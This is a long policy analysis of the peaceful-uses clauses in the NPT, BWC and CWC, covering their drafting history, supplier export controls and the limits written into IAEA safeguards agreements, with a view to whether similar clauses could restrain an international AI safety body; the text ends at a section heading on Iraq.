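# Peaceful-uses clauses in weapons treaties, and whether one could limit an international AI safety body

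## What peaceful-uses clauses promise, and whom they bind

A peaceful-uses clause in a weapons treaty promises that controls on the weapon will not block civilian use of the technology behind it. Three treaties have such clauses: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC). Each treaty combines different kinds of promises addressed to different people, though the wording overlaps heavily and diplomats tend to speak of a single principle. A good part of nearly sixty years of argument comes from confusing these promises.

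The clauses address the problem that some equipment and processes serve both civilian and weapons purposes. Trade officials call such goods dual-use. The enrichment process that makes fuel for power reactors also makes highly enriched uranium for weapons, as Goodman (2026) points out in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*. A fermenter can grow microbes for a vaccine or a weapon, and the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Update to the Australia Group’s Common Control List of Dual Use Biological* lists it with freeze-dryers and aerosol chambers as equipment for both peaceful research and weapons production. The control list of the Australia Group (2026), an association of exporting states, covers chemical reaction vessels between 100 and 20,000 litres whose inner surfaces are glass, titanium, tantalum or one of several other materials. That includes a lot of the equipment at an ordinary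 pesticide or drug factory.

A treaty that bans a weapon and controls the equipment for making it can therefore end up regulating the industry that uses that equipment. According to the US government's article-by-article analysis on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, developing countries negotiating the CWC feared that other states would use the ban as a pretext to gain an "unfair competitive advantage" over their chemical industries.

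Part of the policing happens through safeguards, which states without nuclear weapons accept under the NPT. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and accounts for nuclear material to verify that nobody diverts it to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes safeguards as technical measures that states accept by concluding an agreement with the agency. At the end of 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*).

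The rest is mostly export controls, which are national rules that forbid the transfer of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. Exporting states coordinate their lists in supplier groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has grown from seven states to 48, and Maletta and colleagues stress that it is not a treaty and does not legally bind its member governments. The Australia Group coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods. It has 42 member countries plus the European Union, according to the US export-licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). Its *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) ranges from fermenters to complete high-containment laboratories.

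### The wording of the three treaties

Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Parties have this right without discrimination and "in conformity with Articles I and II", which forbid states to pass on or acquire nuclear weapons. All parties also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and have a right to take part in it. Those in a position to do so "shall also co-operate" in developing peaceful applications, with due regard for the needs of developing areas.

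Article X of the BWC begins with a commitment to the fullest possible exchange, in almost the same words that end Article IV of the NPT. It also requires parties able to help to cooperate in applying biological discoveries to preventing disease and to other peaceful purposes. Its second paragraph requires parties to implement the convention in a manner "designed to avoid hampering" economic or technological development, or cooperation in peaceful biology. An earlier version of that phrase also appears in the NPT, but outside Article IV.

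The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has the longest version, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*. Its first paragraph repeats the duty not to hamper economic and technological development. The second sets out a right to research, produce, trade and use chemicals, a duty to facilitate exchange, and three undertakings about the parties' own trade restrictions. In its analysis, the US government ranks the article among the most difficult compromises in the convention.

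| | NPT | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings clause | Article IV(1) | None in Article X | Articles VI(1) and XI(2)(a) have a similar effect: a right to make and use chemicals, subject to the convention |
| Duty not to hamper | Article III(3), for safeguards only | Article X(2), for the whole convention | Article XI(1), for the whole convention; Article VI(11), for controls on civilian chemistry |
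| Duty to facilitate | Article IV(2) | Article X(1) | Article XI(2)(b) |

A savings clause bars anyone from reading a treaty as affecting a right that states already have. Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation to the NPT's 2000 review conference, uses the term for Article IV(1) in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, published in Arms Control Today, and notes that many multilateral agreements contain such a clause. Article IV(1) gives states no new rights. Goodman, who spent thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, likewise writes that the treaty recognises the right as part of a state's wider sovereignty over its resources, but neither grants nor expands it. A country that joins the NPT keeps the freedom it had before, except the freedom to have nuclear weapons. The CWC has roughly the same effect without the "nothing in this treaty" wording. On the US government's reading, Article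 XI(2)(a) means that states keep all their existing rights over chemicals except where the convention or other international law specifically limits them.

A duty to avoid hampering peaceful uses governs how a treaty is carried out, and its scope depends more on its placement in the text than on its wording. In the NPT, the duty appears in Article III(3) and applies to "The safeguards required by this Article", so it is a rule for inspections. The paragraph mentions trade in nuclear equipment only as one of the things that safeguards must not obstruct. In the BWC and the CWC, the duty applies to the convention itself, so it covers the laws and licensing offices through which a government gives effect to the convention. A diplomat who wants to quote "avoid hampering" against another country's licensing office therefore has a stronger textual basis under the biological and chemical treaties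 than under the nuclear one.

The duty to facilitate sounds the most generous but is the hardest to hold anyone to. Wulf argues in Arms Control Today that "facilitate" is far weaker than "shall", and that "fullest possible" leaves open what is possible. This is slightly unfair to Article IV(2), because its second sentence does contain a "shall", and Goodman counts that sentence among the article's specific obligations. But the sentence only requires parties to "co-operate in contributing", and only if they are in a position to do so.

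The drafters wrote a firmer promise in Article V of the same treaty, which covers peaceful nuclear explosions. Under it, states without nuclear weapons "shall be able to obtain such benefits" through an international body, at a charge that excludes research and development costs. Article IV(2) provides for no such body and sets no such rule on charges. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, concludes that none of the three treaties obliges a party to transfer technology, and that all three set requirements that the importing state must meet first.

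The treaties also differ in what they protect. The NPT and the BWC refer to "peaceful" uses and purposes without defining the word. The CWC mostly protects "purposes not prohibited", which Article II defines. These include protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity, according to the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention. A factory making rocket propellant for an army therefore serves a purpose the CWC does not prohibit, though few people would call its work peaceful.

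### Whom the promise restrains

A government that invokes one of these clauses might be objecting to how others read the treaty, what the treaty's inspectors do, another party's national controls, or the rules of a group outside the treaty. How strongly the clause's wording supports the objection varies greatly across these cases.

The NPT's savings clause most clearly limits how the treaty itself may be read, since its operative verb is "interpreted". It blocks the argument that the treaty must forbid enrichment because the treaty exists to stop the spread of bombs and enrichment helps to make them. Goodman, who is sceptical of expansive claims about rights, accepts that the NPT generally permits both enrichment and reprocessing (recovering plutonium from used reactor fuel), so long as states do not use them to make weapons, but he denies that it names a right to either. In his view, what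 a state may do depends on the prohibitions and inspection duties in Articles I to III, and Article IV does not protect a secret programme. The savings clause itself mentions only Articles I and II; the duty to accept inspection comes directly from Article III.

The most precise limits in these treaties are in the provisions on inspection, not the peaceful-uses articles. Article III(1) of the NPT confines safeguards to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that a state keeps its obligations under the treaty, and Article III(3) adds the duty not to hamper development. The CWC goes further and addresses the organisation by name. Its Technical Secretariat, whose staff carry out inspections, must avoid "undue intrusion" into permitted chemical activities. The organisation must verify in the least intrusive manner consistent with doing the job on time and efficiently, and it may request "only the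 information and data necessary". A plant manager can use that last rule to challenge a specific question from an inspector, which is hard to do with a general duty not to hamper development. However, the limits do not protect a state from the consequences of cheating. Goodman reads Article III(3) as not limiting penalties when a state breaks its safeguards obligations or when the IAEA cannot verify that its programme is peaceful. The BWC has no inspectorate, so its duty not to hamper development falls on governments alone.

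Most of the dispute over peaceful-uses clauses concerns other parties' national export controls. No party can object to all such controls, because Article III(2) of the NPT requires one. States may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. The parties disagree about controls that go further. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states that has pressed hardest for peaceful-uses rights, regards restrictions on peaceful nuclear transfers as inconsistent with Article IV, as Maletta and colleagues record. The United States has answered that Article IV gives no unconditional right to technology, and that the supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's aims.

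Lawyers are divided along the same line. Daniel Joyner, a law professor, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Joyner on the NSG* (2011) that suppliers act unlawfully when they sell only to countries that accept extra inspections or agree to buy their fuel from a multinational centre. He holds that such conditions infringe the right in Article IV(1) and "arguably" breach the duty in Article IV(2). His emphasis on the first paragraph is surprising, since only the second is about exchange between states. He treats non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament as three equal purposes of the treaty, so that a policy which curtails one of them violates the whole bargain. Wulf replies in Arms Control Today that the United States attached conditions to nuclear supply before the NPT existed, that supplier states of every kind have continued to do so, and that the parties knew this when they made the treaty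 permanent in 1995.

Another reply to Joyner, the Hudson Institute's *Misinterpreting the NPT*, distinguishes two claims: that a state may develop any peaceful nuclear technology it wants, and that others must supply it. According to the paper, the best case for the first claim is the *Lotus* principle, named after a 1927 court judgment, that states may do what international law does not forbid. But if that principle leaves one country free to build an enrichment plant, it also leaves another free to refuse it the parts, unless Article IV(2) takes that freedom away, and the verb in that article is "facilitate" rather than "supply". On the wording alone, Joyner's critics have the stronger argument. His position depends on the theory of the equal bargain, which Wulf rejects because he thinks non-proliferation was the treaty's main purpose and benefited states without nuclear weapons as well.

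**Supplier groups outside the treaty.** Developing states have long regarded the NSG as a supplier cartel with no mandate from the NPT. Legally, however, such a group is not a party to any treaty. The US government makes this point about the Australia Group in its analysis of the CWC. Because no treaty established the group and its decisions bind nobody, the US view is that the convention's ban on certain restrictive agreements does not apply to it. Oddly, this means that the looser an arrangement is, the safer it is from a peaceful-uses clause. A complainant can still challenge each member's own licensing decisions, which leads back to the argument about national controls. The UN Security Council is even harder to challenge. Its power to impose sanctions comes from the UN Charter, and Goodman observes that the NPT did not affect that power.

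Most later disputes depend on which of these four a government means, and governments do not always distinguish them. Iran's claim that it may enrich uranium is about what the NPT's peaceful-uses article means. Its claim that sanctions violate the same article is much broader, because it would make the article govern what other states and the Security Council do. The NPT has no procedure for settling disputes. The CWC requires the parties to consult one another, but a case goes to the International Court of Justice only if both sides consent, and the US government reads the convention to mean that its own organs cannot impose an answer.

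### The question for AI

An international AI safety body would face a harder version of the same problem. Some proposals call for a frontier-risk body with a mandate limited to severe risks from the most capable AI systems. But AI technology is general-purpose, and more than a billion people use it. The chips that train a dangerous system also run harmless ones, and there is no separate civilian chip that controls could exempt. The United States already restricts exports of advanced semiconductors, and SIPRI describes China's objections to those restrictions at the UN.

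Some people fear that a body with authority over the most dangerous AI systems would gradually extend it to all the others, perhaps by widening its definition of severe risk or by demanding ever more information from ordinary developers. A peaceful-uses clause in the founding treaty is one possible protection, but it would have to restrain the treaty's own institution. Article IV of the NPT, though famous, does little of this. The NPT's limits on safeguards and the CWC's rules for its inspectors are closer models. Their wording alone cannot show whether such limits have ever held an institution back in practice, or whether they could hold back one with power over AI.

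## 1965–1987: The NPT promise and the suppliers who restricted exports

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft of the NPT in 1965, and neither had an article on peaceful uses. States without nuclear weapons came to fear that controls would keep them from civilian technology, that inspectors would double as industrial spies, and that they would have to rely on the countries that kept their weapons for fuel and equipment. Shaker, who sat in the Egyptian delegation during the negotiations, describes these fears in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980).

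These fears had some basis. A US law of 1946 had prohibited all exchange of nuclear information with other countries (Bailey, Guthrie and colleagues, *PPNN Briefing Book*, 2000), and Congress did not allow civilian cooperation until 1954. In August 1966 the United States raised the subject of peaceful nuclear explosions, which were then seriously proposed for digging canals, and made clear that only the nuclear-armed states should have the devices. According to Shaker, this set off the wider quarrel, because if the treaty reserved one civilian use for the nuclear powers, it might reserve others.

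Rich countries were as anxious as poor ones to keep their freedom to use nuclear energy. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told parliament in April 1967 that the country's future as a modern industrial state depended on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. This freedom became the most tangible thing that these countries could get in return for renouncing nuclear weapons, and they wanted it in writing.

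### How Article IV got its wording

The main negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired it, wrote the joint drafts and decided which amendments to accept. Mexico suggested an article on peaceful uses in March 1967, and the joint draft of August 1967 contained one. The article was a single paragraph containing the savings clause, already in its final wording, and a right to take part in exchanging information. It did not mention equipment or materials, and it did not require any state to help another.

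Every part of Article IV that resembles a duty came later, in response to amendments and complaints from states without nuclear weapons. Shaker's account lets readers compare what these states asked for with what they got.

| Who asked | What they wanted | What the final text has |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, August 1967 | Regular transfers of fissile material from nuclear-armed states at a reduced price | Nothing |
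| Mexico, September 1967 | A "duty to contribute" to other countries' civilian programmes | "shall also co-operate in contributing" |
| Romania, October 1967 | The right "on a basis of equality" | Nothing; Canada said that "without discrimination" already meant this |
| Brazil, October 1967 and February 1968 | A right to develop nuclear explosives for civil purposes | Nothing; Article II forbids it |
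| Italy, February 1968 | A separate paragraph on the supply of fissile material and equipment | "equipment" and "materials" added to the exchange of information |
| Nigeria, February and March 1968 | An undertaking to facilitate exchange, in place of a right to take part in it | Both the undertaking and the right |
| Chile, May 1968 | Attention to countries with little nuclear industry | "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas" |

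The Mexican amendment came closest to creating an enforceable claim. Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, quotes the Mexican delegate, Jorge Castañeda, who wanted technical assistance to be a right for the countries receiving it and a legal duty for those able to provide it. Castañeda argued that states which gave up their own nuclear experiments should in fairness share the scientific benefits of other states' experiments. Timerbaev, who negotiated for the Soviet side, writes that Washington disliked such proposals and that Moscow was not enthusiastic about them either.

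The objections in Geneva came from the West. Canada feared that other states would read "duty" as an unrestricted obligation to meet every request. Britain thought some countries might expect to receive for nothing what others had worked hard to produce, and the United States called the wording too sweeping. Castañeda had already conceded to the committee that the obligation would be "imperfect and general" and that its practical value would depend on the will of the nuclear powers. The co-chairmen then replaced the duty to contribute with a duty to "co-operate in contributing", which Shaker considers weaker still.

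Italy, though a rich ally of the United States, sided with Nigeria because it worried about its fuel supply. It had little coal or oil, and it remembered its difficulties in getting German coal during the Second World War. By 1964 it was running three power reactors and depended mostly on the United States for enriched uranium. The Italian delegate said that good intentions in the treaty would mean little unless states could count on supplies at all times. The drafters responded by adding two nouns to the treaty text. The General Assembly also added a statement to the preamble of its resolution commending the treaty that signatories "will be able to acquire" fissile material and the equipment to process it, but because the statement is in a resolution's preamble, it does not bind suppliers.

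Goodman, drawing on Shaker's volume, reports that several countries also proposed amendments spelling out rights to fuel-cycle technology, such as enrichment and reprocessing, and obligations to supply fuel. The drafters adopted none of them, and Goodman considers the resulting vagueness deliberate. Even so, some in Washington thought the treaty conceded too much. Timerbaev quotes Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, as saying that the "ransom" for the signatures of the non-nuclear states had got rather out of control.

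### What Washington told diplomats and senators

How far the right extends depends partly on the meaning of "manufacture" in Article II, which forbids states without nuclear weapons to manufacture them. The treaty does not define the word. In February 1966 Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, described manufacture as a long ladder and asked on which rung the treaty should block the climb. She said that a ban on the last step would come very late and that a ban on laboratory research would be intolerable. In November 1967 Switzerland sent the co-chairmen a note saying that it understood "manufacture" to exclude enriching uranium or extracting plutonium for civil purposes, and that they could confirm this.

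The United States declined to give a complete definition but came close to the Swiss position. William Foster, the director of the US disarmament agency and its representative in Geneva, told the Senate in 1968 that an activity would tend to break Article II if the facts showed that its purpose was to acquire an explosive device. Building a prototype bomb, or components that had no other use, would count as manufacture. Enriching uranium and stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not, provided that both were under safeguards. He said the treaty would also permit plutonium-fuelled reactors, fast breeder reactors and research on metallic plutonium, a material of obvious interest to bomb designers. Safeguards alone would not prove that an activity was innocent, he said, but they would help to allay suspicion.

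Goodman reports that American diplomats told other delegations the same thing about enrichment during the negotiations. He regards these statements as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted the text jointly. They carry more weight than most testimony officials give to win over their own legislature, because foreign governments heard the same message before they signed.

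American officials emphasised the duty to help other states when they spoke at the United Nations, and the limits of that duty when they spoke to the Senate. Presenting the final wording of Article IV at the UN in May 1968, the US representative described the sharing of technology as a right of the non-nuclear states and "a commitment to action" by the nuclear powers. Seaborg told one Senate committee that states would have to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to, and that reciprocity might be a factor. In hearings in 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission said that Article IV would not compel the United States to start costly new programmes or to meet every request. It also said that the article would not override the Atomic Energy Act or end the commission's discretion to decide each case separately. Goodman adds that the United States also ruled out any effect on intellectual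 property and export control policy.

A careful lawyer can reconcile the two versions, but a minister in Lagos or Mexico City who knew only the UN speech would have expected more than the commission thought it had promised.

### Three readings of the same right

Governments and lawyers have drawn incompatible conclusions from this history. Many developing countries hold that Article IV protects the entire fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. They can point to the words "inalienable", "all the Parties" and "without discrimination", and to the fact that Articles I and II forbid only weapons and other explosive devices. They also argue, as Goodman records, that the treaty does not separate "sensitive" technology from the rest, so suppliers should not do so either. Some claim that "the fullest possible exchange" gives them a right of access to the technology, and that a supplier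 that withholds it violates the treaty. Jonas and Braunstein (2018), in *What's Intent Got to Do with It?*, note that some of these states speak of "nuclear apartheid". Timerbaev writes that some developing countries went further and claimed that non-proliferation placed no limit on the exchange promised in the second paragraph of Article IV, because only the first paragraph refers to Articles I and II. Suppliers replied that this contradicted the spirit and meaning of the treaty.

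Foster's testimony is good evidence for part of this reading. Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), by the physicist James Acton, interprets it to mean that Foster thought Article IV permitted nearly anything short of building a bomb, so long as the work was under safeguards and the intent was peaceful. Acton cautions that nobody can establish intent in practice, and that one paragraph of Senate testimony does not settle a point of international law. The testimony does not support the claim of access, and the drafters' refusal of the amendments counts against that claim.

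Goodman makes the right conditional on Articles I to III. He accepts a presumption that nuclear work under safeguards is peaceful, but holds that a state forfeits it by diverting material or hiding activities from inspectors. Article IV itself weakens this position because it names only Articles I and II. The parties have since partly addressed this. In a note to his chapter in Sokolski (2010), *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the policy analyst Robert Zarate points out that the 2000 review conference described the right as one to be exercised in conformity with all three articles. The Non-Aligned Movement's summit used the same wording in 2006. So the states that have pressed hardest for the right have accepted in writing that it depends on safeguards, although Iran has since relied on the full-fuel-cycle reading to resist demands that it stop enriching.

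Zarate goes much further. The treaty's preamble promises all parties the benefits of peaceful technology, and he infers that a state may have to accept the benefits without the technology. He reads Articles I and II as excluding any technology that could help a state manufacture a weapon, and Article III as limiting the right to activities that inspectors can effectively safeguard. His model is Article V, which offers states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without the explosives. By analogy, a state could be refused an enrichment plant as long as someone sold it the fuel.

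Henry Sokolski, who edited the volume, writes that the IAEA loses count of many bombs' worth of material every year at declared fuel-making plants. He also argues that inspectors could not raise the alarm early enough for anyone to stop a bomb made with highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. If he is right, producing these materials cannot be safeguarded, and under this argument Article IV does not protect it.

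This is a serious point, because Foster assumed that safeguards would work when he said enrichment was permitted. But Zarate's reading fits the evidence of what the negotiators agreed poorly. The treaty bans nuclear explosives by name, whatever their purpose, and provides for an international body to deliver their benefits. It does neither for enrichment. Zarate cites delegates who treated fissile material as the essential part of a weapon, but one was a British diplomat speaking in 1962, years before the first draft, and another was a Burmese delegate whose proposal to stop states from producing fissile material never entered the text. Zarate also draws an economic test from the word "benefits", but Article IV contains no such test.

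State practice also contradicts the narrower reading. Sokolski acknowledges that Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa, Iran and the United States all take a broader view of what the treaty protects. In 2004, President George W. Bush asked countries without fuel-making plants to forgo them. Australia, Canada and Argentina were among those unwilling to give up the option.

Jonas and Braunstein offer a plausible explanation of why the argument has lasted so long. The drafters knew about enrichment and reprocessing but chose not to mention them in the treaty. The nuclear powers did not want to recognise a right to these technologies, the other states did not want to disclaim one, and vague language let each group claim success at home. The conditional reading fits the drafting history best. Under that reading, a state in good standing may enrich uranium under safeguards, but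 no one is obliged to supply the equipment.

### India's explosion and the London suppliers

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. India had never joined the NPT, so it did not break the treaty, but Sokolski writes that it had violated pledges not to misuse American and Canadian civilian aid. Most suppliers responded by cutting India off from controlled nuclear goods.

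The explosion drew attention to a gap in the supply rules. Timerbaev explains that Article III(2) of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, does not specify whether the importing country must also accept inspection of its other nuclear facilities. A supplier could therefore sell a safeguarded reactor to India, Pakistan or Israel even if the buyer ran an uninspected facility elsewhere in the country. The treaty also does not list the equipment it covers. A committee of exporters, usually called the Zangger Committee after its chairman, Claude Zangger, had started work on a list in 1971 and published it in 1974.

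Suppliers now wanted rules that went beyond the treaty. They began meeting secretly in London and became known as the London Club, and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By the end of the 1970s, according to Shaker, the club had sixteen members, including the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany as well as the United States, France and Japan. Only four were self-sufficient in nuclear technology and materials. The other twelve bought as well as sold, so the group looks less like a simple cartel than its critics have claimed.

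The group's guidelines, published in the late 1970s, listed the goods that should trigger safeguards and set common criteria for transferring technology. Members were to be especially careful with enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production. Some reactors use heavy water, which can help a country make plutonium without enriching uranium. Shaker identifies another aim, which he thinks legitimate, of stopping exporters from competing for orders by offering laxer safeguards. The guidelines did not close the gap that Timerbaev describes. Suppliers did not agree until 1992 and 1993 to sell listed items only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

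The United States acted sooner and alone, passing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in March 1978. The act required such comprehensive safeguards from customers and made every partner country renegotiate its cooperation agreement. It also restricted exports of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water plants, and of any unpublished information on how to design, build, run or maintain them. The Atomic Energy Commission had told senators in 1969 that Article IV would leave American discretion intact, and Congress used that discretion in the 1978 act against both allies and developing countries.

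Importing countries objected to the suppliers' guidelines and to how they were drafted. At their summit in Havana in September 1979, the non-aligned states condemned the "monopolistic policies" of nuclear suppliers and conditions that they considered incompatible with their sovereignty. They called for free, non-discriminatory access to nuclear technology and reaffirmed each country's right to set its own nuclear priorities. Shaker shares much of the complaint, though he objects less to the content of the guidelines than to the spirit behind them, which he thinks favoured denying certain technologies to developing countries. He also argues that the suppliers violated the essence of the cooperation prescribed by Article IV when they drafted such rules in secret, without any developing country present.

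Suppliers reply, in Goodman's summary, that export controls make cooperation easier, because exporters are more willing to sell when they trust the buyer not to misuse the goods. They add that the NPT requires some export controls and forbids none. That legal argument is hard to rebut, given the amendments that failed in 1967 and 1968. But the complaint about how the suppliers acted still stands. States had accepted restrictions on themselves in a negotiation where they could at least propose amendments, and a smaller group then changed the terms of trade without consulting them.

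Joining the treaty also gave developing countries little preference in trade. At the first review conference, in 1975, they asked suppliers to favour parties to the NPT over outsiders. The nuclear powers in the treaty agreed to do so for technical assistance but not for exports of nuclear plants. Even the strict American act of 1978 allowed cooperation with countries outside the NPT if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Shaker writes that the only developing countries with working nuclear power stations up to 1972 were India and Pakistan, which had not joined the treaty but had received American and Canadian finance for the stations.

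### Two attempts at a settlement

The United States wanted other countries to share its new doubts about plutonium. At a conference in Salzburg in May 1977, several governments resisted, saying they would need plutonium as fuel in an energy crisis. Leaders of seven industrial powers, meeting in London the same month, agreed on a study. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation opened in Washington that October with about forty countries, and more joined later. It examined every stage of the industry, from uranium mining to waste, and finished in early 1980. Its organisers had agreed at the outset that it was a technical exercise, not a negotiation, and that no government had to accept the results. These terms made the study easy to join but left it unable to settle who had to supply what to whom.

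The IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply, which began work in 1980, took over the task of negotiating. It sought terms on which importing countries could rely on nuclear supplies and exporters could rely on the importers. It started slowly, spending part of its first two sessions on the composition of its bureau, the rotation of its chairmanship and the distribution of papers, according to a United Nations conference document. It also decided to make every effort to decide by consensus, which in effect allowed any determined supplier or importer to hold up a text. At the third session, members listed eight headings for future work, the main one being "Principles of international co-operation", without first seeking even provisional agreement on them.

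Developing countries had considerable hopes for this committee. According to another United Nations document, the General Assembly was planning its own conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation and invited the IAEA to contribute, referring in particular to the committee's progress. By the time the conference met in the spring of 1987, the committee had made little progress. A paper from the conference, United Nations (1987), restates the principles that developing countries wanted everyone to accept: every state may develop its own peaceful programme according to its priorities and needs, and should be free to acquire the technology without discrimination.

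Suppliers still insisted that the terms belonged in bilateral agreements. At the IAEA's General Conference later in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl accident, delegates discussed a resolution on sharing nuclear safety technology. Canada said it could supply such technology bilaterally only to countries that had a nuclear cooperation agreement in force with it. A supplier that would not waive its conditions for safety technology was unlikely to waive them for an enrichment plant.

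The Committee on Assurances of Supply ended in 1987 without agreement. A speaker at that year's IAEA General Conference complained that it had failed after more than five years of work, and that the more faithfully developing countries kept treaties such as the NPT, the less they benefited from nuclear energy. The second complaint was exaggerated, though a country comparing itself with India in 1972 might have agreed with it.

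### What the duty to facilitate produced

The clearest results are in technical assistance. Goodman reports that the IAEA spent $2.5 million a year on it in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. Most of that sixty-fold rise reflects inflation, world population growth and the agency's larger membership. After adjusting for these, Goodman finds an increase of about 50 per cent, and the figure is similar if one compares the spending with the growth of the world economy. That is roughly 0.7 per cent a year over 56 years. The money supports work such as radiotherapy for cancer and the release of sterilised insects to suppress disease-carrying pests.

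It is hard to say how much of this the NPT caused. The IAEA is older than the treaty and would have run an assistance programme anyway, and the rules for its own assistance funds treat members the same whether or not they have joined the NPT. Goodman credits the treaty with part of the growth, because donors gave extra money to projects in NPT countries as a visible reward for joining. Shaker confirms that this had started by the late 1970s. The United States began to favour NPT parties when it allocated its contributions in kind, including an annual gift to the IAEA of $50,000 worth of nuclear material, and the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada made similar offers. The rewards were small, and each donor decided for itself what to give.

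Most nuclear cooperation happens through contracts between companies and agreements between governments. Six countries had nuclear power in 1968 and 31 have it now. Goodman thinks the evidence that export controls held countries back is weak. The spread of reactors supports him on ordinary power stations, but not on enrichment and reprocessing, where suppliers were openly trying to hold countries back. At the end of the 1970s, Shaker listed stricter export conditions, public opposition and new safety rules among the reasons governments had cut their plans for nuclear power.

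Enrichment technology spread in these years, but Article IV had little to do with it. In September 1968, two months after the NPT opened for signature, the non-nuclear states held their own conference in Geneva. Switzerland proposed that the nuclear powers give access to their secret enrichment methods. The conference weakened this to a request that they periodically tell the IAEA what they might declassify, and Shaker found that the request had no apparent effect. In March 1970, West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed to jointly develop the gas centrifuge, which uses much less electricity than the American method. That October, the United States signalled that it might share its own process with Western Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan. Shaker attributes this change to the European competitor rather than to the conference.

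## 1970–2014: Limits written for the nuclear inspectors

Article III(3) of the NPT includes a duty not to hamper development, but it does not specify how many inspectors may come, how often, or which parts of a plant they may enter. States settled those questions in 1970 and 1971, when a committee of the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member governments that oversees the agency, negotiated a model for the safeguards agreements that the treaty requires. The committee was open to every member state, according to Rockwood's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

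The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), is usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Each state signs its own agreement with the agency based on this model, so the agency is a party and has obligations to the state under the agreement.

### The rules and their exceptions

Paragraph 4 repeats the duty not to hamper development and adds that safeguards must not unduly interfere with running nuclear plants. Other paragraphs turn these general duties into rules that a government can check.

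| Limit | Paragraphs | Rule for the agency | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1, 2 | Verify only that nuclear material does not go to weapons or other explosive devices | None |
| Secrets | 5 | Protect commercial and industrial secrets | Specific information may go to the Board and to staff who need it |
| Information | 8 | Require only the minimum; examine sensitive designs on the state's premises if it asks | The agency may ask the state to clarify any report (69) |
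| Inspectors | 9, 85 | Obtain the state's consent to each inspector | Repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board |
| Access | 76(c) | Keep routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and the plant's records | Special inspections (73, 77) |
| Effort | 78–80 | Stay below a yearly maximum of routine inspection | Special inspections; a new maximum if the state agrees and the Board finds it reasonable |
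| Materials covered | 112 | Apply safeguards to newly listed materials only if the state accepts the change | None |
| Disputes | 20–22 | Accept binding arbitration if either side asks for it | Board findings that the agency cannot verify non-diversion (19) |

Strategic points are places in a plant where measurements and surveillance together give inspectors all the information they need under normal conditions. The agency and the state specify these points in a separate document, the subsidiary arrangements. On a routine visit, an inspector may go to those points and read the records, but has no right to go elsewhere in the building.

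Each power reactor adds 50 inspector-days to a country's yearly maximum for routine inspection. Paragraph 80(a) allows one sixth of a person-year per reactor, and paragraph 109 defines a person-year as 300 days, counting a day as one inspector on site for up to eight hours. The allowance is pooled, so a country with ten reactors may receive 500 inspector-days spread unevenly among them. A country that thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on one plant is entitled to consultations under paragraph 82.

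The limits are far higher for plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. The IAEA formula allows up to 30 × √E inspector-days a year, or 450 if that is greater, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger. For plutonium, E is the weight in kilograms. A plant that processes 900 kg a year may receive 900 inspector-days. Because the formula uses a square root, a plant that processes four times as much, 3,600 kg, may receive only twice as many, 1,800.

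Paragraph 112 prevents the IAEA from widening its inspections by redefining nuclear material on its own. The Board can add to the list of nuclear materials under the agency's founding statute, but an addition has no effect under a state's agreement until that state accepts it. A frontier-risk body that could redefine "severe risk" by itself would not have this limit.

Several of these limits apply only to routine work. If the agency considers its information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may exceed the yearly maximum and go beyond the strategic points. But under paragraph 77 the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, needs the state's agreement to the extra access. If they disagree, the dispute goes to the Board, where member governments decide, or to arbitration. If the matter is urgent, paragraph 18 lets the Board call on the state to act without delay, even while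 a dispute is pending.

### Iraq and the limit that nobody had written down

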